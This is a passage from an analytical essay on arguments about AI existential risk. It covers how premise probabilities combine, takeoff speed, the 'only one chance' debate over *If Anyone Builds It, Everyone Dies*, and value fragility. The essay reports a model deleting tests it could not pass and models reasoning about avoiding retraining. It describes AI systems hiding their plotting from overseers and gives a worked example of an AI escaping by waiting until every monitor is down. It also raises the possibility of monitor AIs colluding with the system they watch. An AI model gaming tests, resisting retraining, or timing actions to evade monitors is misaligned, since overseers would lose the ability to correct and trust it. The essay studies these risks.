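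Aschenbrenner's row bears most directly on takeoff, because takeoff speed influenced the estimate for disempowerment. The numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and damage are the same as Carlsmith's, but the overall probability is only a tenth as large. Part of the gap comes from longer timelines and a suspicion that the AI systems' values might not be so bad. The rest comes from giving disempowerment 20%, on the grounds that people could correct the problem fairly easily unless there was a sudden takeoff or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time.

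### Splitting the gap between two people

When two people disagree about the total, we can work out how much each premise contributes to the gap. Suppose one person's total is 100 times another's, with one premise ten times higher, a second premise also ten times higher, and the rest the same. Each of the two premises then accounts for half of the gap. Logarithms extend this to less convenient numbers, because they turn multiplication into addition:

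share of a premise = log(ratio of the two people's numbers for that premise) ÷ log(ratio of their two products)

The next table applies this formula to Kokotajlo and three of the others. I use the product of each person's premise probabilities, which is 44% for Kokotajlo. A negative share means that Kokotajlo gave the premise a lower probability than the other person did. Because of rounding, some columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

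| Premise | Kokotajlo and Garfinkel | Kokotajlo and Carlsmith | Kokotajlo and the anonymous reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 20% | 8% | −5% |
| Incentives | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 34% | 29% | −2% |
| Damage | 13% | 15% | 74% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 40% | 2% |
| Catastrophe | 6% | 1% | 11% |

In these comparisons, the premise that matters most depends on who is disagreeing. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel disagree most about alignment difficulty, Kokotajlo and Carlsmith about disempowerment, and Kokotajlo and the anonymous reviewer about damage.

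How much a premise matters also depends on how the argument is divided into premises. In the six-premise version, alignment difficulty accounts for 31% of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, and disempowerment accounts for 33%. The three-premise version combines damage, disempowerment and catastrophe into one premise, which accounts for 55% of the gap. The division therefore changes which premise looks like their main disagreement, even though their views stay the same.

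Wallace gave the first premise a probability of 10%, a figure that few people who follow AI closely would now defend. That premise explains more than 60% of the gap between Wallace and Kokotajlo over the five premises for which Wallace gave numbers. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a 75% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045, which is in some ways a harder test than Carlsmith's first premise. But making the first premise certain would raise Carlsmith's own total only to 7.9%, so rapid progress in AI leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

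### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They first forecast alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. The median answers were 80% for possibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their median direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%.

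These forecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did, but thought the risk was lower. So someone can be skeptical of the risk without being optimistic about alignment.

Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, which is 25 times lower than Carlsmith's product. On the log scale, disempowerment accounts for about two thirds of the gap, damage for 30%, and catastrophe for 27%. The first three premises together reduce the gap by 22%.

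After the first four premises, Carlsmith's cumulative probability that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage was 13.5%, and the superforecasters' was about 10%. They nearly agreed on the chance of an unprecedented technological disaster. Almost all of their disagreement was about what would follow, and whether people would regain control of the systems.

Carlsmith pointed out that the last premise, that the loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is substantially a matter of ethics, and was disinclined to defer to forecasters on it. That seems right, since a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of good judgment about whether a future run by machines could be a good one. Whether humans will be disempowered is an ordinary forecasting question, but a very long-range one, and nobody has a record on those.

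More discussion might not have brought the sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither side moved the other much. One participant later complained that their group hardly argued, so the result may partly reflect a lack of effort. The Forecasting Research Institute has since studied what drives the disagreement.

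### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Some critics object to the whole method. Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of breaking an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and concluding that the event is very unlikely. Soares compares the steps to coin tosses, because people who want to sound reasonably unsure drift towards 50% on each one, and n such steps give 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5%, and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

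The standard example is Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Trump survived them all. A candidate who gets through the first three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, and so is likely to get through the rest. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that a forecaster has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened and then estimate the next stage in that world. People often say they are doing this while still picturing the world they started with.

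A hidden common cause makes the problem worse. If one fact would make several premises true, then seeing the first few come true is evidence for the rest. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith suggested a few facts that might do this, including a fast or concentrated takeoff and general civilizational incompetence. Soares also thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because ability could pass through that range very quickly. If so, the damage and disempowerment premises are almost the same, and multiplying their probabilities counts one doubt twice. Carlsmith was sympathetic and considered revising the probability for disempowerment.

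Soares's reason for raising the probability of disempowerment is much weaker if takeoff is gradual. If AI systems spend years able to cause a great deal of damage but unable to take over, people could have several disasters to learn from, as the superforecasters seem to have expected.

Carlsmith's main reply to the objection that multiplying steps biases the answer downward was that some claims really do require many things to go right. The objection would be silly if applied to a prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. Any version of the AI argument needs at least two steps, since somebody has to build the AI and people then have to lose to it, and Carlsmith thinks three is close to the minimum. Carlsmith's own three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. This is only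 weak evidence against the coin-toss theory, because Carlsmith chose those numbers after getting used to the longer argument and tried to keep them consistent.

Soares also argued that survival can be the outcome that requires several conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research community that takes the problem seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get only a 22.5% chance of survival. Those weren't Soares's real numbers, and Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three conditions. But the example shows that the result can depend on whether survival or catastrophe is treated as the outcome that requires several conditions.

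Lifland, the reviewer with an overall estimate of 30%, made a similar complaint. Forecasters who start from catastrophe ask whether some particular set of systems would overthrow humanity. Lifland preferred to ask whether the world will reach a state in which no company or government deploys a system that could. That question makes it clearer how many actors would all have to behave well. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is important but thought that forecasting a good future in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

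The available numbers allow a rough estimate of the bias. Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Kokotajlo's direct estimate is about one and a half times the product of his premises. The superforecasters' direct estimate is five times the product of theirs, although medians for separate questions don't have to multiply to the median for the whole. In all three cases the direct or shorter estimate is higher, as the critics would predict. But even a fivefold correction is far smaller than the differences between reviewers, so most of the disagreement must have another source.

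The bias could also distort the ranking of the premises. If forecasters don't adjust enough as they go along, their numbers for the later premises will be too low, because those premises need the most adjustment. Disempowerment is fifth in the list, so its position may explain some of its large share of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still collect estimates of the overall risk, but rarely of separate premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate any of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still found few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios or comparing their importance.

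*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the largest recent survey, asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk over the next five years. They saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 if things carry on as they are. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost. The results show that experts expect serious trouble, and the superforecasters of 2023 expected a fair amount too. The survey provides no new evidence on whether people would recover from it.

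A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's respondents fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who start from one of these views may choose their probabilities for all the premises to fit it. Splitting the gap between two such people by premise would then show six differences that all come from the same disagreement.

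Two writers have published breakdowns of their own. One is a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, quotes the blogger's five stages in a long rebuttal:

- there is a 90% chance that people eventually build superintelligent agents;
- there is a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them;
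- there is a 30% chance that better methods fail too;
- there is a 40% chance that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss;
- there is an 80% chance that the systems are then able to kill or disempower everyone.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five stages gives 2.6%, which the blogger still considers appallingly high. Two of the stages concern alignment. If both kinds of alignment were certain to fail, the total would rise elevenfold to 29%, whereas making alignment difficulty certain multiplies Carlsmith's total by only two and a half. Much of this difference comes from how the two writers divide the problem into stages.

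Harms accuses the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had already answered that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. Harms is unconvinced, and gives an example where the method exaggerates the danger. If humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and someone puts the chance of surviving each year at 99%, the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Harms uses this to warn against picking a plausible number for each stage without thinking hard about that stage, but it also supports the blogger's point that the error can go in either direction. Harms's more damaging criticism is that the five stages leave things out. The blogger separately puts the risk from misuse at 8%, three times the figure for misaligned AI.

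Alexander adds up the chances of different ways of losing. Alexander gives a 20% chance that AI systems will want to eliminate humanity when they first reach the point where people could no longer stop them. If they don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that something else permanently ruins the future, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with terrible values, or a war before that point. Assuming that systems which want to eliminate humanity succeed, the total is 44%. More than half of that comes from the second group, which includes outcomes that don't involve misaligned AI.

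One of Alexander's comparisons is rather like a deletion test. The 20% estimate would be 50% if companies took only as much care as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. On this view, the extra care companies already take removes more than half of the danger from AI that wants people gone.

### How much difference a slower takeoff makes

None of these breakdowns has a separate number for takeoff speed, though a few people have estimated its effect in other ways. The most direct estimate comes from an online discussion of *The Problem*, in which Yudkowsky's institute states the classic argument. One of its defenders asked whether having three years to work with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived would change the conclusion. Shlegeris replied that it would make the question far more complicated, and that working through the complications made AI takeover look about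 three times less likely. In the same discussion, Shlegeris put the overall chance of takeover at about 35%.

Soares had considered almost the same question years earlier and given nearly the opposite answer. AI that helps with AI research might determine whether the final period lasts three months or three years, but Soares thought this mattered much less than how well prepared people were when it began. The defender in the later discussion argued similarly that nobody can forecast such a period with much confidence, and that if one of the ways it might save humanity failed, the others probably would too.

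Another participant was more hopeful about how the extra time might help. This person thought there was about a 60% chance that AI systems wouldn't scheme against people until some time after they had surpassed top human experts at nearly everything. In that case, people could hand alignment research over to the AI systems. The participant gave this whole scenario about a 35% chance. This estimate is also a product of stages, but here the stages lead to survival, so Soares's objection would suggest that it is too low.

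The blogger's fourth stage allows another rough comparison. In it, the blogger assumes that dangerous AI systems will make some failed attempts before they can succeed, and that people will probably respond by shutting the systems down. If a jump in ability removed those failed attempts and nothing else changed, the blogger's total would rise from 2.6% to 6.5%, a factor of two and a half. Alexander sees a difference of 20 percentage points between a good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team that its company rushes. That figure combines time with talent and resources, so time alone should account for less.

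These are a few people's guesses, and only Shlegeris's directly compares a gradual takeoff with a fast one. If the leaders of Yudkowsky's institute divided their own estimate of over 90% by the factor of about three, they would get a little over 30%. At that estimate, catastrophe is no longer nearly certain, but the risk is still easily large enough for a sensible government to plan around. A gradual takeoff would have to help far more than Shlegeris thinks it does to bring the risk down from 90% to a level that a government could reasonably ignore.

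## Testing the claim that there is only one chance

Yudkowsky doubts that a gradual takeoff would help much. He argues that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when AI systems could take control if they were misaligned, and nobody will be able to undo a mistake at that point. The claim that humanity gets only one chance at this "critical try" is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares. Reviewers have argued at length about whether the claim makes sense without fast takeoff.

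### Whether the book needs an intelligence explosion

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, originally called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows." Yudkowsky and Soares say that people will fail at alignment because they can't learn from their mistakes. Collier replies that this is true only if today's systems are so unlike superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. She thinks that if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, people should get more than one chance.

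In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms points out that most of the book's argument doesn't depend on speed. AI minds are alien and opaque however quickly they arrive, and nearly any AI with goals would find power useful. In the book's fictional takeover, the AI can't improve itself much until humanity has already lost. Harms defends the claim that there is only one chance by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid because a miss would kill everyone. On Harms's reading, Yudkowsky thinks current alignment research is relevant but insufficient.

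The asteroid example shows that people can have relevant experience and still get only one chance, but not that they will miss. A space agency with decades of experience might well hit the asteroid, and the book's online supplement acknowledges that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have a solid understanding of what they are doing.

In response, Collier withdrew the remark about the intelligence explosion but kept the underlying objection. She agrees that the chance of superintelligence killing everyone is unacceptably high. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the book that it certainly would, so they have to show that current techniques will fail, not just that they might. Collier can't see how they could show that unless the first dangerous system is radically different from its predecessors.

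Shlegeris finds the same gap in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But superintelligence may arrive in a very different world, where researchers have worked with powerful AI for years and have often seen it misbehave. The conclusion in the book's title also requires assuming that none of these differences would matter, and Shlegeris says the book hardly discusses that assumption.

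Collier and her critics also argued about Sable's escape, which comes after its developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight. Collier sees this as a sudden jump. One of the book's defenders answered that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, thanks to three engineering advances comparable to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The defender added that, in the book, models as far back as 2024 had thought about avoiding retraining. Another reader, who thought the book had a good answer, still noted that Sable starts thinking in a new way that makes it more capable and defeats the monitoring tools at the same moment. Collier seems right that the story contains a jump. But the argument may not need every event in the story, and Yudkowsky has a separate argument meant to work without a jump.

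### The dragon

He gave it in an online discussion with Shlegeris. Suppose you are raising a dragon in your city. While it is small, you can study it, train it, and survive your mistakes. One day it will be strong enough to defeat your army and burn the city. Everything you learned from the small dragon then has to work on the large one the first time.

If the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, you have longer to study it, but you still can't observe how it behaves with the power to burn the city until it has that power. If there are instead a hundred dragons, growing at different rates and each trusted by its owner to be loyal, at some point they will together be strong enough to burn the city, and you will again be relying on what you learned when they weren't. Yudkowsky concludes that spreading the leap over time, or dividing it among many dragons, doesn't remove it.

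The book calls the two situations Before and After. Before, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist people's attempts to change its goals. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. A reader discussing *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), quotes the supplement's explanation of why tests Before are poor evidence about After. In the supplement's example, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, so you try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the job, and he has never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

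This is also a possible answer to Kraus, who asked in Lawfare what separates the AI that people can safely test from the AI that could kill them. Bob could get away with more as a real dictator than as a mock one, even though he is no cleverer. What an AI could get away with can also change without a jump in intelligence.

A participant in the discussion with Shlegeris compared the problem to testing cars and satellites. Crash tests are good evidence about a car because the cars on the road are almost exact copies of the ones tested. Satellites are harder to test, since no vacuum chamber fully reproduces years in orbit, and many fail. Superintelligence would be like a satellite that runs different software in "test mode" and "launch mode," when engineers can test it only in test mode. An AI that can recognize a real opportunity to take over can switch modes by itself.

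### Whether safeguards would fail in the new situation

Shlegeris accepts that nobody can remove all the risk of moving from Before to After. But Yudkowsky's argument requires that lessons from Before will *probably* fail After, and Shlegeris says the dragon example doesn't show that. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though the conditions are different.

To argue that a safeguard would fail in conditions where nobody could test it, one has to say what is different about those conditions and why the difference would break the safeguard. Engineers can test a bridge only before it opens to the public, for example, but opening it doesn't change the steel. Shlegeris names one difference that might break an AI safeguard, which is that the AI may be working against its overseers. If it is, whether they notice a problem is closely tied to whether a takeover would succeed,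 and the AI's good behaviour before it is able to take over is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. If the AI isn't working against them, he sees much less reason to expect things to go wrong just when it becomes able to take over.

The dragon argument is therefore persuasive mostly because it assumes that the dragon wants to burn the city. Likewise, nobody would worry about promoting Bob if he were honest. Having only one chance makes bad goals much more dangerous, but it is no reason to think that the AI will have them.

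Yudkowsky also argued that safety techniques were already failing, citing Anthropic's Sonnet model, which was deleting tests that its code couldn't pass instead of fixing the code. Shlegeris answered that many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted this sort of cheating years before it became a problem. He would be more worried if every tenfold increase in computing power brought strange behaviour that researchers couldn't have found in weaker models, and he didn't think there had been many such cases. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter what people could have discovered if they didn't discover it. This is a fair point about how careful people are likely to be, but it would apply equally if they had fifty chances, so it doesn't show that they will have only one.

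### Whether there will be a decisive moment

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on AI forecasting, denies that there will be a critical try. He compares AI with genetically engineered humans. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually be smarter, stronger and healthier than everyone else, but nobody would ever build "the superhuman." Each generation would be somewhat more capable than the last, and engineered people would gradually take over more of the wealth and the important jobs. Barnett expects AI to gain control in similar waves, with developers fixing the faults of one version in the next, as they did, for example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became hostile to users.

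Somebody replied that what makes a try critical is that people would lose control if it failed, and this need not happen at any particular level of intelligence. To deny that there will be one, Barnett has to claim that people could contain every failure, however capable AI became. His own comparison suggests otherwise. He grants that the engineered humans would at some point be able to seize power by force, and from then on everyone else would depend on their goodwill. That is roughly what Yudkowsky means by After. Barnett has given a good reason to think that people might not notice the moment when it came, which isn't very reassuring. (They might also lose control slowly through markets without any seizure of power, but that is a different argument.)

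Collier has a better reason to doubt that the critical try comes at a fixed point. Whether an AI can take over depends on the world around it as well as on its ability. The biologists she has spoken to doubt that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover stories without many slow experiments. Barak adds that as AI improves, people who use it will also get better at defending themselves and at research on controlling it. A system that could have taken over the world of 2025 might have no chance in a world full of trustworthy AI.

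People may therefore be able to postpone the critical try. One participant in the discussion with Shlegeris could imagine gaining 10 to 50 years this way. But that participant thought it more than 60% likely that by the end of that time AI systems would run everything, still wouldn't be robustly aligned, and would gradually displace humans.

The balance of power can shift quickly even when AI improves gradually. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, gives the example of chess. Computers had been improving steadily for decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against one, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. A decade would be plenty of time to react, but if AI in general improved several times faster than chess programs did, the same shift might take only a year or two.

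### What people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and they can study how AI might deceive its developers before it can do so successfully. Developers can also keep training AI systems as their ability rises, so they don't have to go from weak systems to highly capable ones in a single step.

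Christiano worries that nothing forces companies to use what they could learn. They can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may push ahead until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't make the scientific problem much harder. He has since become less confident that takeoff will be gradual. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, by which he means that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

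The philosopher William MacAskill goes further than Christiano. In his review of the book, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, he describes alignment as a process of bootstrapping, in which people align an AI slightly below human level, get its help with the next one, and so on up. He therefore thinks that whether humans can align a strong superintelligence is the wrong question. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the same point about existing models. Techniques that worked on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can handle the much smaller change from about GPT-5.2.

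AI could help a lot with making later models safe. One participant in the discussion with Shlegeris imagined a company whose AI systems are better than the best human researchers and spend 20% of their labour on the safety of future models. By this person's rough estimate, the company would get the equivalent of about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts every two months. The estimate assumes that the AI systems are already trustworthy, and one of the book's defenders objected that this assumes the very thing in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also think such an AI would be too dangerous to trust. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* objects that they assert this without much of an argument, since there are many kinds of AI and, as with people, many ways to work out what each can be trusted with.

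But a chain of small steps isn't necessarily safer than one big step. Suppose each of ten generations has a 97% chance of passing good goals on to the next, and nobody notices when one fails. The chance that all ten succeed is only 74%. MacAskill's approach is much safer than this if people can spot a bad generation and replace it before it trains its successor. Its safety therefore depends heavily on whether a misaligned generation would show signs that people could detect.

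### When AIs would plot and when they could win

Shlegeris usefully separates the level of ability at which AI systems start plotting against people from the level at which they could win. He sees no strong reason why these should be close together. Humans, for example, are smart enough to plot against one another, but individual humans generally aren't smart enough to overpower humanity.

If AI systems could defeat humans long before they started plotting to, people would have a period with AI that was more capable than themselves and wasn't trying to harm them. They could use that AI to work on alignment. Shlegeris admits that such systems might be useless for alignment work.

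If AI systems start plotting long before they could win, people can catch the clumsy early attempts that *Continuity Assumptions* relies on and test remedies. Similarly, someone breeding dragons for intelligence would see them scheming while they were still too small to do much harm, and could look for a breeding programme that prevented it. But breeding from the dragons that seem loyal might also favour good liars.

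If the two levels are close together, people get little benefit whichever comes first. They have hardly any time with powerful AI that is on their side, and hardly any time with weak AI that isn't. Takeoff speed matters here because it determines how much time a given gap provides. In the case where plotting comes first:

time to study plotters = (level needed to win − level where plotting starts) ÷ rate of improvement

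On an invented scale of ability, AI systems start plotting at 40 and could win at 90. That 50-point gap gives people five years if the systems improve by ten points a year, but only five weeks if they improve by ten points a week.

A commenter on Barak's review objected that AI systems may learn to hide their plotting long before they could win. If they can hide it reliably from level 50 onwards, people can study plotters only between levels 40 and 50. That period lasts one of the five years, and what people learn in it has to remain true up to level 90. The plotters they catch may also be a poor guide to the ones they miss, because the skill that lets a system avoid detection could change much else about how it behaves.

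Barak thinks that such long concealment is very unlikely. In his version of the story, a succession of Bobs start out doing an intern's work, then manage teams, and perhaps one becomes the real mayor of a town. Every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other tasks. Barak instead expects people to see increasingly large failures. If things still ended badly, he says, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all." He also doubts that one generation would wait quietly for a later one to take over. A commenter asked whether he would still think so if the generations were perfectly allied and didn't care which of them won. If they weren't allied, a system that expected a successor with different goals might try to take over despite poor odds, which would warn people.

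Another commenter, on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, thinks AI systems may be getting close to being able to hide their misalignment. The commenter says Anthropic's methods for checking whether its models are misaligned depend heavily on the models being unable to cover it up, and that this is becoming less reliable as the models improve. If that is right, researchers may have only a short time to study AI systems that plot but can't hide it, even in a gradual takeoff.

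### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky gave Shlegeris an example to show why lessons from earlier failures would not be enough. Suppose 24 things change between the time when people can learn from failures and the time when a failure kills them. People notice earlier versions of twelve of these changes. They foresee another six and deliberately recreate them in weaker systems. The last six take everyone by surprise. Two thirds of the solutions that worked in testing survive these surprises, but the other third fail and everybody dies.

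A commenter thought this was a strange conclusion when two thirds of the solutions had worked. Who is right depends on what the solutions are for. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with a two-thirds chance of holding, and they succeed or fail independently. If all three have to hold, the chance of survival is

2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 30%

If any one of them is enough, people die only when all three fail, so the chance of survival is

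1 − (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 96%

The first calculation applies when each safeguard deals with a different fatal problem. The second applies when safeguards back one another up, for example if any one of three monitors can trigger a shutdown. A real company would presumably have both kinds of safeguard. With three fatal problems and three independent safeguards against each, the chance of survival is 89%.

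All these figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something defeats all of them at once. Then the 96% chance of survival applies only in the other 70% of cases, and the overall chance falls to 67%. Using ten safeguards instead of three would raise the chance above 99.99% if they failed independently, but with the shared weakness, no number of safeguards could raise it above 70%.

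An AI working against its overseers could make the safeguards fail together by choosing when to act. Suppose three monitors are each down on a third of days, independently and at random. An AI that tries to escape on a random day will run into at least one working monitor 96% of the time. An AI that can tell which monitors are working will wait for a day when all three are down, which comes once every 27 days on average. It can then escape without anyone having seen it try. Testing each monitor separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still works as often as before.

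Safeguards could fail together in other ways. A single change in how an AI thinks could defeat every tool that reads its thoughts, as happens with Sable. If the monitors are themselves AI systems, they might help the system they are watching.

An AI can pick its moment only if it knows when the safeguards are down. People could keep that information from it or stage fake opportunities to escape, so that it could never be sure an opportunity was real. The participant who made the satellite comparison doubted that anyone could build a fake good enough to fool a superintelligence. Someone else answered that people could use fakes on weaker systems first and improve their methods. Neither could say how capable an AI would have to be before the fakes stopped working, and the chance that the safeguards fail together depends more on that than on the number of safeguards.

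### If mistakes stay correctable

To apply the deletion test, we deny that one mistake could take people past the point of no return. We don't deny that such a point exists, because that is part of the conclusion. A permanent loss of control has to become permanent at some point, so if people could correct every mistake forever, disempowerment would be impossible by definition. Suppose instead that whenever an AI system goes wrong, people can still shut it down, find out why, and try again.

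Near-certain catastrophe doesn't follow any more. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to fail because they can't learn from the failures that matter most, and now they can. Catastrophe would require people to waste one chance after another. If they get five clear warnings and have a 60% chance of ignoring each one, independently, the chance that they ignore all five is about 8%. But these decisions may not be independent. If people ignore the first warning because stopping would cost too much money, they will probably ignore the second for the same reason, and the chance of ignoring all five could be close to 60%. The risk could still be high enough for a sensible government to plan around, but the argument for that would depend on competition or carelessness, not on having a single chance.

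Most of the critics don't go this far. Shlegeris and Christiano expect a critical try but think people can learn a lot before it. For Shlegeris, that is enough to reject the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, though his estimate of 35% is still high. He would endorse a book arguing that humanity's survival is unclear, that none of the reasons for hope is airtight, and that many of them require every company with dangerous models to be competent about safety. MacAskill is more optimistic and puts the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on what one counts, but still calls the risk of a takeover enormously important.

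## Testing the claims that alignment is hard and that small errors are fatal

A single chance is much more dangerous if the AI has bad goals. Defenders of the classic argument give two reasons to expect bad goals. One is that alignment is hard. The other, known as value fragility, is that even a small error in an AI's values would ruin the future.

These claims make more sense together, though people usually argue about them separately. The miss is how far an AI's values fall from what people wanted, and the tolerance is the largest miss people could live with. A pilot who touches down 100 metres late will be fine on a long runway but may go into the sea when landing on an aircraft carrier. The table uses an invented scale to show how the miss and the tolerance combine.

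| Miss | Tolerance | If the AI gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Disaster |
| 2 | 10 | Acceptable |
| 20 | 10 | Disaster |
| 20 | 30 | Acceptable |

An alignment error is catastrophic only if it exceeds the tolerance for error, so a miss of 2 can be fatal in one case and a miss of 20 harmless in another. Measuring both the error and the tolerance on a single scale is a simplification, because values can go wrong in many directions, and the tolerance might be wide in some and zero in others.

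### Leaving out one value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the classic case that alignment leaves very little room for error. It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. An AI with every human value except this one might work out the single best experience and replay it forever. Another AI might know which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky thinks several omissions would be this bad, but not all of them.

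Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't give up endless repetition as pointless, because it is pointless by human standards, and an AI that lacks those standards has no reason to rewrite its goals to fit them. It also wouldn't need boredom to succeed, since it has to explore only until it finds a good option and can then stick with that option forever. Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures we couldn't understand, but he expects one full of paperclips.

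A popular summary of the thesis compares human values to a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. Phone numbers are arbitrary, so neighbouring numbers reach unrelated people. The comparison only works if values are like that too.

### Getting every value slightly wrong

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in an AI's values are fatal. Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely, which reveals little about what happens when an AI gets every value slightly wrong. Human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators hardly ever do. Grace suspects that in 2009 people expected to write down human values by hand. Forgetting boredom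 would then be a natural mistake, but a system that learns from huge numbers of examples makes different ones.

Grace argues that some error in an AI's values must be tolerable, because humans already disagree with one another. If you could live with a future run by other people, you should be able to live with one run by an AI whose values lie within the human range. Laws and incentives can keep a wider range of values in check, as they do for most people with harmful values, though this range is probably narrower for more capable creatures. Grace can't think of a slight error that would be catastrophic. An AI might care a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy, for example, but it's hard to see why that would be a disaster.

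The comparison with faces has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the most face-like image possible. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce a pattern that nobody would recognize as a face. A superintelligence that acted on its learned values might behave more like the search than like the generator.

Carlsmith thinks the danger from small errors in an AI's values depends largely on how extreme the optimization is. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness and someone who wants the highest average happiness would both cure malaria today. If each had a galaxy to fill, the first might create as many happy beings as possible, while the second might create a few ecstatic ones. Nobody knows how extreme the optimization has to be before such small differences matter. Carlsmith also worries that paperclips are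 a misleading example, because they are nowhere near human values. A more realistic example of a small error would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean.

The kind of error matters too. *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that has all the right values and one wrong one in addition. Let U be what people value, W the extra thing, y the best world for people, and x the world that the AI chooses by maximizing U + W. Since the AI prefers x to y,

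U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(y) + W(y), and so U(y) − U(x) ≤ W(x) − W(y)

People therefore lose no more than W gains. The mistake hardly matters if W can change by only one unit and a good future is worth a million, but the guarantee is worthless if W counts paperclips without limit. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once fully spelled out, and that spelling them out is the fragile part. One commenter objected that even an omitted value might survive as a by-product, just as people today produce plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to. That is possible, but people would be relying on luck.

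### An optimizer that knows about one good out of two

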